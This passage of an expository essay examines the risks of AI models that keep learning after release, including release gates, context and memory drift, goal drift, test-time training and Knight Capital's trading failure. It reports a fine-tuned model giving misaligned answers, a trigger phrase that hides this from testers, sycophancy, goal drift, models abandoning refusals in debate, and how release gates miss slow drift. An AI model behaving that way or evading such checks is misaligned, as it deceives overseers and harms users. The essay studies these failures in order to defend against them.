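These cases seem to favour training a model thoroughly and then leaving it alone. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argue the opposite. They call the usual approach "train-then-fix" and say that it only postpones the problem, because the world changes around a fixed model in four ways:

- The model's own actions change its surroundings, as when a recommendation system alters its users' tastes.
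- Conditions change independently of the model. Seasons turn, markets shift and machinery wears out.
- People change their goals, or the law changes them.
- Situations arise that the training never covered, including rare disasters.

A fixed model therefore either gets worse or needs people to step in, and Behdin and colleagues argue that both carry risks. In their simulation of a pendulum with a rusting joint, a fixed controller fails as the friction increases, while one that keeps learning maintains its performance. They accept that some tasks don't need continued learning. Checkers, the game Samuel's program struggled with, is one of these, because Schaeffer and others solved it in 2007 and a program can now play it perfectly without learning anything more. Their argument applies where the task is too complicated for any model to master but a reward signal is still available after release.

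Their two commercial examples are Cursor Tab, with the 21% and 28% figures, and Lyft, the American ride-hailing company. In 2021, Lyft began using a system that learns while it matches drivers to passengers. They report that the system produced more than $30 million a year in additional revenue and millions of additional rides.

Lyft's system learns much faster than Cursor's. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe how it estimates V(s), the amount a driver at a given place and time can expect to earn over the next few hours. Every few seconds, the system matches waiting passengers with available drivers to make the total value of the trips as high as possible. It then corrects its estimates:

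V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γ^d · V(s′) − V(s))

Here r is the fare, s′ is the place and time at which the trip ends, and α sets the speed of learning. The factor γ^d slightly reduces the value of later earnings, based on the trip's duration d. Suppose a driver starts in an area with an estimated value of $200 and earns $20 on a trip to an area worth $210. Ignoring the reduction for time, the trip was worth 20 + 210 − 200 = $30 more than expected. With α = 0.1, the estimate for the first area rises to $203. Samuel's checkers program corrected its scores in much the same way.

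Lyft's engineers limited what this learning could do. They calculated the estimates as a weighted sum of factors such as area, time and type of vehicle, because they considered deep neural networks "not transparent enough" to use in real time for such an important part of the business. A separate procedure matches drivers to passengers and never assigns two drivers to the same passenger, though if the estimates are wrong, it may assign a driver who is too far away.

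Testing the system on half the passengers in a city would have moved drivers around and affected the other half too, so Lyft switched the whole system on and off in each region for a month. The effects took two to three hours to settle, so each on or off period had to last more than four hours. With the system on, the share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13%, cancellations by passengers fell by 3%, and the share of five-star ratings rose by 1%. Behdin and colleagues describe these trials as a check on safety as well as performance, but Lyft reported only measures of service and revenue.

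### The case for a frozen model

A frozen model's main advantage is that evidence about it stays valid. The proofs about the ACAS Xu networks still hold because nobody has changed the weights. If a frozen model makes a mistake, engineers can study the weights that produced it. Users can't teach it bad habits the way they did with Tay. Its performance may decline as the world changes, but not because it is learning to exploit a faulty reward.

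A system that learns also does not always do better than one that doesn't when conditions change. When part of the F-15's tail was frozen in place, the pilots gave both their best and their worst ratings to the learning networks.

Behdin and colleagues reply that the large body of research on safe reinforcement learning reflects the need for adaptation. But research into making adaptation safer doesn't prove that adaptation is safer than a fixed model. Their practical advice also depends on having a fixed model. They recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback policy for when the learning system behaves unexpectedly. The obvious fallback is a fixed model that engineers have tested beforehand, and it must still be safe enough to use in an emergency.

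Much of the disagreement disappears if periodic retraining is one of the options. Behdin and colleagues accept that it counts as continued learning, but they object that people usually decide when and how to retrain. They would prefer the learning system to decide for itself. In unexplored surroundings, such as another planet, it may have to. For a programming assistant or a chatbot, leaving the decision to people allows them to test a new version before release, and giving that up would gain little when the automated cycle already takes only five hours.

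Their argument also assumes, as they acknowledge, that the reward signal can be trusted. They give click rates, revenue and acceptance rates as examples of reliable feedback, but GitHub's experience casts doubt on acceptance rates. The thumbs signal in ChatGPT probably looked reliable too, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A company may not discover that its signal is misleading until after it has trained a model on it.

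Changes in the world are a good reason to replace a frozen model regularly, but they do little to justify letting its weights change without a check. Lyft's system is a partial exception, because conditions in a city change within hours and the matching rules limit the damage from a bad estimate.

### What a release gate catches

A release gate works best against faults that somebody has thought of. Cursor's tests can detect a version that solves fewer programming tasks, and OpenAI can now test for sycophancy. Tests for known faults accumulate, so a hack that got through once should be easier to stop next time. Retraining can also weaken a model's earlier safety training, so developers need to repeat old tests as well as add new ones.

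Slow changes are harder to catch. Suppose each version of a programming model edits code 1% less often than the one before, and the gate compares each version only with its predecessor and rejects a drop of more than 2%. Every version passes, but after 34 releases in a week the model edits 29% less often. A stricter threshold may not help, because random variation can hide small changes. If a model solves about half of 500 test tasks, chance can easily move the result by two percentage points. A better solution is to also compare each version with a fixed one from a month ago, and to watch trends in real use, as Cursor did with the editing rate.

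Because the weights stay frozen between releases, a company that has kept a copy of the previous version can restore it exactly if a fault gets through. But a gate does not protect people who use a faulty version before anyone notices. A company retraining every five hours could have produced about 24 versions in the five days or so that OpenAI's update was in use, and an engineer would also have to work out which of them introduced the fault.

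The check that came closest to stopping the GPT-4o update was testing by OpenAI's experts, who spend significant time with each new model. Nobody could do this properly for five versions a day. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. If it made one for each of 100 companies and updated all of them every five hours, it would release about 3,400 versions a week. People could still write the tests, approve a plan for the changes in advance (as some regulators already allow) and try out a sample, but nobody would have talked to most versions before they reached users.

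## Language models that change while in use

A chatbot's behaviour can change between releases even when its operator doesn't change the weights. Its context grows with every message, and many chatbots carry notes about a user from one conversation to the next. Some experimental models also adjust their weights as they read. How well a test run before release still predicts a model's behaviour depends on whether its context, notes or weights have changed.

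### Learning from the context

If a prompt contains the pairs "pot, top" and "now, won", followed by "tip", a language model will probably continue with "pit". It has picked up the rule from two examples without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that a context has the same effect as a particular change to the weights. The proof concerns the basic block of a transformer. In this block, an attention layer combines the current token with information from earlier ones into a list of numbers, which a small network of weighted sums then processes.

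Call the list a when the model sees the token alone, and a + δ when it also sees the context. If W stands for the weights in the first layer of the small network, the context changes that layer's sums from Wa to W(a + δ). Dherin and colleagues looked for a weight change ΔW that would give the same sums without the context:

(W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ)

Many changes satisfy this equation. The smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

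ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / |a|²

Here Wδ is what the context adds to the sums, aᵀ is the list a written as a row, and |a|² is the sum of the squares of its entries. For example, suppose a layer has a single unit with weights 3 and 2. If a is (1, 0), the unit's sum is 3. If the context adds δ = (0, 1) to a, the sum becomes 5. The formula gives a weight change of (2, 0), and the new weights, 5 and 2, produce a sum of 5 from (1, 0) alone.

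The proof requires only that the list a not consist entirely of zeros and that the layer after attention compute weighted sums. The attention layer can work in any way. Real transformers also add a layer's input back to its output, so for them the equivalent change affects the layer's constants as well as its weights. Dherin and colleagues checked the result on a 10-layer transformer trained to predict simple linear functions. The original model with the context and the altered model without it agreed to within about a millionth.

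The model never makes this weight change, and the change is different for every token. In the example, a second token with a = (0, 1) and the same δ would need the weights 3 and 4. An engineer therefore can't convert a prompt into one new set of weights and verify that instead. Dherin and colleagues found a single change that works approximately for many tokens, but only in a one-layer model with the same simple task. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the theory and also tests it on linear functions.

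As the context grows, the successive weight changes take the form of gradient descent, the usual method of training. Dherin and colleagues point out that any sequence of changes can be written that way, so their experiment is better evidence that something like learning takes place. The model's error fell in much the same way whether they put the examples in its context or fine-tuned it on them.

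Anyone who can write in a frozen model's context can therefore change its output the way a weight change would, without access to the weights. But people can read a context, and deleting it completely undoes its effect. They can't test every context in advance, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of just ten tokens.

### Memory between conversations

Stored memory also works through the context. A program saves short notes during a conversation, such as "the user is a nurse", and puts the relevant ones into the context of later conversations. The weights stay the same, and the operator can correct or delete a note.

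A wrong note in a chatbot's memory can affect its answers for months. Suppose a user asks a medical question on behalf of a friend who is a nurse, and the chatbot records that the user is a nurse. It may later give the user advice about doses that assumes medical training. Testing the chatbot with an empty memory cannot reveal this problem, and the user may not know that the note exists.

### Drift in long conversations

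Language models often do worse when they get instructions over several messages instead of all at once. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) gave 15 models the same instructions both ways and found that performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions were split up. The models tended to guess a solution too early and then rely on it.

Newer models still do worse when instructions arrive in pieces over a conversation. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on 627 tasks, scored from 0 to 1. Splitting up the instructions lowered the models' scores by roughly a quarter on average. GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell the least (by 0.137), and Qwen3-14B's fell the most (by 0.224). Grok 4.5 scored highest with complete instructions, but its score fell more than Luna's, so a good result on single prompts doesn't guarantee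 a good result in conversation.

To find out how much of the performance loss in conversation came from the models' own replies, Li and colleagues replaced all the earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and had the models write their final answers again. The average score rose only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577, but it rose by 0.223 on tasks that involved calling functions and fell by 0.133 on programming. Among tasks graded as pass or fail, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, since the models' answers varied between runs even at temperature 0. The models' own replies therefore seem to explain only part of the well-established loss of performance in conversation.

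Conversations can also change the opinions a model expresses. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after various activities:

| Activity | GPT-5 | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Debate with another model, stated answers changed | 54.7% | 24.9% |
| Same debate, choice of action changed | 40.6% | 40.0% |
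| Reading long political texts, stated answers changed | 13.5% | 18.4% |
| Researching the topics online, stated answers changed | 1.7% | 10.6% |

The debates were about moral dilemmas and safety questions. In separate tests of persuasion over up to ten rounds, models' stated answers changed early, while their choices of action kept changing as the conversation went on. A good argument ought to change some answers, so a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake. But one model had answered each safety question and another had refused, so a debate could also lead a model to abandon a justified refusal.

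### Drift from a goal

Models that carry out long tasks can drift away from their instructions. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) measured this over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens, and every agent it tested drifted to some extent. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. Each model managed a simulated share portfolio with instructions to maximise profit, while messages and news urged it to favour the environment. The drift at each step was

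drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money following the goal − money against it) / total money

If 80% of the money goes toward the goal and 20% goes against it, the drift is 0.2. The newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had almost no drift over 30 steps.

The result was very different when the newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. Other models seemed to identify the correct goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently in all the portfolio tests. The experiments used ten runs per model and one simulated market, so they show that a model can inherit drift but not how often this happens in practice.

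Menon and colleagues also tested whether a new instruction could redirect a model. After the model had spent 15 steps maximising profit, they changed its system prompt to tell it to minimise emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. The GPT models, the Gemini models and the version of Sonnet that reasons before it acts did switch. A new system prompt was OpenAI's first remedy for the sycophantic GPT-4o, but in a long task an operator may also have to remove the old conversation.

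### Limiting drift from inside

A model's general manner can change too. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studied three open models with 27 to 70 billion weights. The researchers recorded the models' activations (the numbers inside a network while it processes text) when the models answered normally and when they played 275 roles, such as a consultant or a ghost. The difference between the average activations in the two cases gave a direction, and a model's position along it measured how much the model resembled the usual assistant.

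Lu and colleagues then simulated 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models stayed close to their usual position when they helped with programming or writing, but drifted in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Their position depended mainly on the user's latest message, so changing the subject may often bring a model back.

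The researchers also found a way to limit this drift. Let p be the model's position along the direction v, and τ the lowest position they allow. Whenever p falls below τ, they change the activations h to

h + (τ − p)v

For example, if τ is 5 and p is 3, the correction adds 2v and brings the position back to 5. In two of the models, the correction cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that used role-play to get around the safety training, without lowering performance on four tests of ability.

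Like the F-15's floating limiter, this correction doesn't require anyone to understand the weights. But a model's position on the assistant axis is only moderately correlated with harmful answers, so the correction can make them less likely without ruling them out.

### Weights that change as the model reads

In all the cases so far, the weights stay the same. Test-time training changes them during use, so that a model can store some of what it has read in its weights instead of keeping the whole text available to its attention layers. The simplest version, which *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) uses as its starting point, repeats four steps:

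1. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token.
2. It reads the token that actually comes next.
3. It calculates its error, ℓ = −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to that token.
4. It adjusts its weights slightly to reduce this error, and moves on.

In symbols, the weights W after token t are

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

The gradient ∇ℓ measures how the error changes with each weight, and η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose only two tokens are possible and a single weight z determines the probability of the first, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If z is 0, p is 50%. When the first token appears, the gradient is p − 1 = −0.5, so with η = 1 the weight rises to 0.5 and p to 62%. If the token appears again in the same situation, p rises to 71%. The model has stored the pattern in its weights and would still predict it after the text had left the context.

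"End-to-end" means that developers choose the starting weights with these later adjustments in mind, so that the model is good at both learning from text and predicting it. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) adds this ability to existing models by letting some of their weights, called "fast" weights, change during use while the rest stay fixed. The experiments, on models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, measure how well the models use long documents, which parts of the method produce the gains, and whether general knowledge declines. They do not test whether safety training remains effective after the weights change.

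Other designs differ in what changes and when. *Titans* (2025), by Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google, adds a separate memory network that changes most when the text is surprising, as measured by the gradient, and gradually forgets old material. *Nested Learning* (2025), by some of the same researchers, treats a model as a set of parts that learn at different speeds. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model write its own training material about a passage and rewarded it when that material improved its answers without the passage in view. Its accuracy reached 47.0%, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone, but repeated updates made it forget earlier passages.

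The most important difference for control is how long the changes last. If the operator restores the starting weights after each document, this erases any unwanted change. If the changes remain, one user's text can affect the answers another user gets, and mistakes can accumulate.

No developer of a widely used chatbot appears to have announced that its model changes its own weights during conversations. *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning (Chen, Sun et al., 2026), still describes static pre-training as inherent to modern large language models. The June 2026 experiments used small models, which also suggests that the technique is at the research stage. This isn't proof, since companies reveal little about their systems. Even Cursor's frequently retrained models change their weights only between releases.

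### Small updates with broad effects

If models do begin to keep such changes, a small update may affect much more than its own subject. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the answer contains an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some recommended that AI enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice to a user who was bored. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate of misaligned answers was about 6%.

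In their control experiments, a model fine-tuned on secure code didn't become misaligned. Neither did one trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The effect therefore depended on the context in which the model learned to write insecure code, as well as on the code itself. The version published in *Nature* in January 2026 reports misaligned answers in up to half of cases with some newer models.

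*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, found a likely mechanism. Certain patterns of activation, including one associated with morally questionable characters, became stronger in misaligned models. Strengthening that pattern made a normal model give misaligned answers, and weakening it made such answers less common. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour. This fits Lu and colleagues' conclusion that training only loosely ties a model to its role as an assistant. An update that makes one kind of bad answer more likely can also strengthen a general pattern that produces others.

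In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a certain phrase. The model then gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and almost none otherwise, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would probably have approved it.

### Keeping safety training intact

Training on even harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. This is a form of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns a new task gets much worse at an old one. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measures the damage and tests ways to reduce it.

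One of their measures, VISAGE, estimates how much a model's weights can change before its safety training fails. The researchers alter the weights in 100 random directions and record what share of harmful requests succeeds. A success rate of 20% counts as a safety margin of 80, and VISAGE is the average margin. Alignment drift is the fall in this score since the original model:

alignment drift = VISAGE before − VISAGE now

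The score of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, fell from 78.5 to 57.0, a drift of 21.5, after fine-tuning on 3,000 randomly chosen examples of ordinary instructions. Over the same period, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 2.1% to 12.7%.

The margin matters because safety tends to collapse abruptly once the weights change too far, according to earlier work that Bach and colleagues build on. A model close to this point can still pass a test of refusals, much as the F-15 could fly normally when it was close to becoming unstable. However, VISAGE uses random changes to the weights, and real training may push them in a more damaging direction.

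Bach and colleagues found that the examples with the largest gradients, which would change the weights most, did the most harm. Many of these required a very short answer where the model would normally write a long one. Their method first discards examples with an unusually high or low error. It then trains on the remaining examples whose gradients are closest to the median, which make up about a fifth of each batch.

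They compared this with other methods while fine-tuning three models on four tasks in turn: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over the four stages:

| Method | Qwen2.5, 7B | Llama 3.1, 8B | Qwen3, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| Random selection of examples | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
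| Penalty for changing the model's answers (KL) | 33.5 | 43.6 | 17.8 |
| Penalty for changing important weights (EWC) | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
| Separate directions for each task (O-LoRA) | 16.5 | 23.3 | 6.8 |
| Examples with moderate gradients | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |

Selecting moderate gradients did best on all three models, but it required 51% more computing, and the results varied considerably between stages. On Qwen3 its advantage over O-LoRA was small. The Qwen2.5 and Llama models remained much less safe than before fine-tuning, when 2.1% and 3.2% of harmful requests had succeeded. On a second set of attacks against the Llama model, selecting moderate gradients cut the success rate from 27.8% to 5.0%, while EWC raised it to 31.0%. The methods therefore slow the loss of safety training but don't prevent it, and they may not work as well on the much larger models behind leading chatbots.

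*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the reverse problem, in which safety training makes a model less capable. Its method calculates which directions of weight change would affect the model's general abilities and removes those directions from each safety update. If an update is (3, 4) and the first direction matters for mathematics, only (0, 4) is applied. On Qwen2.5-7B, this increased the average gain across tests of safety and ability from 34% to 43%. The same method could in principle protect safety training while a model learns something else. But the calculation is accurate only for small updates, and it protects only the abilities that someone has chosen to measure.

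### What has to be tested again

A test made before release remains useful evidence about a model whose weights are the same, as long as people use it in similar contexts. It says much less about a model that has kept learning:

| What has changed | What the old test still covers | What needs a new test |
|---|---|---|
| The context | The same weights with contexts like those tested | Long conversations, including ones where the instructions change |
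| Stored memory | Answers with an empty memory | Answers with typical notes and with wrong ones |
| Weights restored after each document | The starting weights | Behaviour after reading many kinds of document, including hostile ones |
| Weights that keep their changes | The old version | Everything in the release gate, including safety |

In the last case, emergent misalignment makes it risky to test the model only on the subject of the update. If a model has learned to write different code, developers need to test its medical advice too. They can reuse their old tests but have to run them again, and any proof about the old weights would also need to be redone for the new ones.

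Repeating a test doesn't help much if the test is too small. If a fault appears in one answer out of a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. Nobody could run such a test after each change if the weights change with every token. Developers would have to test the learning procedure instead, by running it on many different texts and checking the resulting models. They could then limit how far the weights may move in use, and restore a tested copy when the weights reach that limit. Such tests would provide evidence about similar texts, but a user could still supply a text of a kind the developers hadn't thought of.

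Replacing a model with a new version can also cause problems in conversations already under way. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) had one model continue another's conversation and found measurable changes in performance even when only the last reply came from the new model. The models' separate test scores didn't predict these changes. Together with Menon and colleagues' results, this means a company that releases a new version every few hours should test each one on unfinished conversations from the previous version, including some that have already gone wrong.

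## Human reaction time and machine speed

When a company releases a new model every few hours, the model's learning and its speed of change are separate problems. The failure of Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, shows that speed can cause harm without any learning. On 1 August 2012, Knight lost over $460 million in 45 minutes through ordinary software that its engineers had written line by line. The software traded faster than Knight's staff could find out what was wrong, which was the danger Wiener originally described.

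### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated the failure, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the agency's findings. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old feature of the program, Power Peg, used a counter to stop once it had traded enough shares. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't check whether Power Peg still worked.

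In July 2012 Knight's engineers wrote new code to replace Power Peg. They reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, a yes-or-no marker on an order. A technician then failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg without its counter and kept sending orders, however many shares it had already traded. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in another 74. The average loss was

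$460 million / 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million per minute

or about $170,000 per second.

Knight's staff had more time to respond before the failure than during it. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", and the market did not open until 9:30. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them.

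Once trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building in one account. They could not quickly tell where it came from, because the account held trades from several sources. Their monitoring screen gave no alerts, did not show the account's limit, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Technicians then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Disconnecting the program from the market would have stopped the trading, but Knight had no guidance on when to do that.

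### Limits that act before a trade

Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the positions were building up, but no program enforced it. The unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, or an average of $148 million per minute. At that pace, the account would have passed its limit in 0.8 seconds. If a program had then blocked further orders, and the loss had stayed in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost about $140,000. This estimate is rough because the trading was not perfectly steady, but it is far smaller than the actual loss. One of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies.

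In November 2010, US regulators had adopted a rule requiring such limits. Under the market access rule, brokers must have controls that block an order before it reaches an exchange if it would take the firm or a customer past a preset financial limit. The controls must also block orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle charges in the first enforcement action under the rule.

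A control of this kind doesn't need to identify the fault. The SEC noted that Knight could have compared the orders leaving its program with those entering it. In its simplest form, the condition is

shares traded for a customer ≤ shares the customer ordered

A program that enforces this condition, like the monitors in aircraft, can work without information about how the main system makes its decisions, even if that system is learning.

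Knight's response to an earlier mistake shows why such general limits are useful. In October 2011 one of its trading desks lost nearly $7.5 million by using leftover test data to quote prices. Knight changed that desk's system and added a check of the test data, but did not consider whether other systems might also send erroneous orders. That check could not have stopped Power Peg, but a limit on the firm's total position could have stopped both errors.

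### Halting a whole market

Exchanges also have limits that apply to everyone. One of them took effect on 6 May 2010, during the flash crash, when American share prices plunged and then largely recovered. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the E-mini, a widely traded contract on the S&P 500 share index, fell 5% in four and a half minutes. CME Group, which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, said in testimony that the price then dropped 12.75 points, or more than 1%, in about half a second. That drop triggered an automatic five-second pause in trading.

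A person needs about a quarter of a second just to press a button when a light comes on, so nobody could have judged that drop and halted trading in time. The five-second pause was also too short for an investigation, but it gave buyers time to place orders. When trading resumed, the price rose by more than 40 points. According to FOW, selling pressure eased and buying increased after the pause, and slides from the SEC (2010) also date the rebound to the pause. The timing is consistent with the pause's purpose but doesn't prove that the pause caused the recovery.

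Regulators later approved a limit for individual shares, known as limit up-limit down, as a pilot on 31 May 2012, according to Cboe, another exchange operator. The rule prohibits trades outside a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. With a band of 5%, a share that has averaged $100 can trade only between $95 and $105. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes. A separate rule halts the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day, and again at 13%, unless it is almost closing time. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

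Price limits would have been only a partial defence against Knight's mistake. In 75 of the 154 stocks, Knight's trades made up over a fifth of the volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In the others, Knight could lose money without moving the price that far, and only a limit on the firm's own position covers this case.

A moving band can also miss a slow fall. If a share loses 0.5% a minute, its price stays only about 1.25% below its five-minute average, well inside a 5% band, but after an hour the share has lost 26%. Comparing each new model only with its predecessor can miss a slow change in the same way.

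With these rules, regulators solved the problem of speed by having people choose limits in advance and machines enforce them, rather than by requiring people to react faster. This is possible because shares, prices and dollars are easy to count. The rules don't measure whether a trade is wise, and exchanges have no comparable number for that.

### How much delay a correction can tolerate

In some cases people don't want to stop a system, only to correct it repeatedly. The mathematics of feedback then sets a limit on how late the corrections can arrive. Let y be the size of a deviation that grows at a rate a, and suppose that a correction of strength k responds to the deviation as it was a time τ earlier:

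dy/dt = a·y(t) − k·y(t − τ)

Any k greater than a makes the deviation shrink if there is no delay. A delayed correction is based on old information, so it is too weak while the deviation is growing and continues after the deviation has disappeared, which pushes the system too far the other way.

In the borderline case between a loop that settles down and one that does not, the deviation swings back and forth without growing or shrinking, as y = cos(ωt). Substituting this into the equation and matching the cosine and sine terms gives

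a = k · cos(ωτ)

ω = k · sin(ωτ)

Dividing the second line by the first gives tan(ωτ) = ω/a. If θ stands for the angle ωτ, this becomes

a·τ = θ / tan θ

For the shortest delay at which this happens, θ lies between zero and a quarter turn. In that range tan θ is always greater than θ, so a·τ is less than 1. This holds for every k greater than a. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, show that the loop is unstable if the delay is longer than its borderline value. No correction of this kind can therefore work unless

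a·τ < 1

Engineers already knew that a particular controller fails if the delay is long enough. Kunisch and Rodrigues write that the literature had not explicitly stated the stronger result that every controller of this type fails beyond a certain delay.

For example, if a fault doubles every hour, a is ln 2, or about 0.693 per hour. Corrections must then arrive in less than 1/0.693 ≈ 1.44 hours, or about 87 minutes. The limit is always 1.44 times the doubling time, and stronger corrections make it stricter:

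| Strength of the correction | Longest delay if the fault doubles every hour |
|---|---|
| k = 1.1a | 81 minutes |
| k = 2a | 52 minutes |
| k = 5a | 24 minutes |

People who see a problem getting out of hand may be tempted to respond more forcefully. If their information is late, a stronger response can make the swings worse.

The same calculation applies to a model that developers keep retraining. Suppose a fault doubled with every release, and releases came every five hours, the fastest pace Cursor has reported for Composer. Corrections would have to arrive within about 7.2 hours. By comparison, OpenAI began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o four days after it started releasing the sycophantic update. The doubling rate is hypothetical, but a response time that is acceptable for occasional releases may be far too long for frequent ones.

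One way around the limit, used by Kunisch and Rodrigues, is to base the correction on a prediction of what the deviation will be when the correction takes effect. The prediction includes the effects of earlier corrections that haven't yet taken effect. If the delay is two hours and the fault doubles hourly, the controller multiplies the current deviation by four and then allows for those earlier corrections. This requires a good model of the fault. If the fault actually doubles every 50 minutes, it will grow by a factor of 5.3 in two hours, and the correction will be too small. Prediction is hardest when a network behaves in ways nobody expected.

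Another way is to stop the system altogether, which a pilot in the air can't do. The condition a·τ < 1 applies to repeated corrections in proportion to the deviation, not to an off switch. Knight needed an off switch, since its server sent unwanted orders at a roughly steady rate and disconnecting it would have ended the problem. In such a case, a delay increases the damage but doesn't make control impossible.

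### Reviewing twice as much code

People can also fall behind a machine because it produces more than they can read, even if each item could wait for hours. This is happening to programmers. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, over 70% of developers said they used AI every day. Programmers usually submit a change to a program as a pull request, which a colleague reads before anyone merges it into the product.

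*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

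| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The company therefore reached its target, although AI may not be the only reason. He et al. compared developers with their colleagues in the same months and estimate that AI raised output by a factor of about 1.5. The exact effect is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use AI.

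The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer kept writing comments on about three a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. The shares in the table understate the growth in unreviewed pull requests because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, about 11 had no human review. By April 2026 there were 310 for every earlier 100, and about 99 of them had no human review, nine times as many as before.

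Despite this, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. If the code had suddenly become much worse, the company would probably have had to undo more of it. He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to fix their AI-written code within a week of merging it. Developers submitted more fixes in that week than after other pull requests, but they also submitted more new features, by almost the same amount, so they were busier overall and there was no clear sign that they were correcting the AI's mistakes.

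These are reasonable grounds for rejecting a collapse in quality, but they do little to rule out slower damage. A team reverses a change only if somebody notices a problem and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. The figures therefore omit undiscovered security flaws and code that works today but will be hard to modify next year. The number of failures can also grow while the percentage stays steady. If a company reverses 2% of its changes, 1,000 changes lead to 20 reversals and 3,100 lead to 62. He and colleagues accept that their measures miss defects, outages and maintenance problems.

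The company in the study was also an unusually favourable case, because it had many new programs and no limit on spending on AI tools. In its older code, the increase in output was small and not statistically significant. The study is still good evidence that review can become the bottleneck, since a less well-prepared company is unlikely to find it easier to read twice as much code.

### What AI reviewers catch

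An obvious remedy is to have AI review the code as well. Yang, He and colleagues tested this in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026). They collected bugs that people had found in 98 open-source projects and traced each one to the pull request that introduced it. AI reviewers then examined these pull requests without being told that they contained a bug. A bug counted as caught if it was among the reviewer's five most serious findings.

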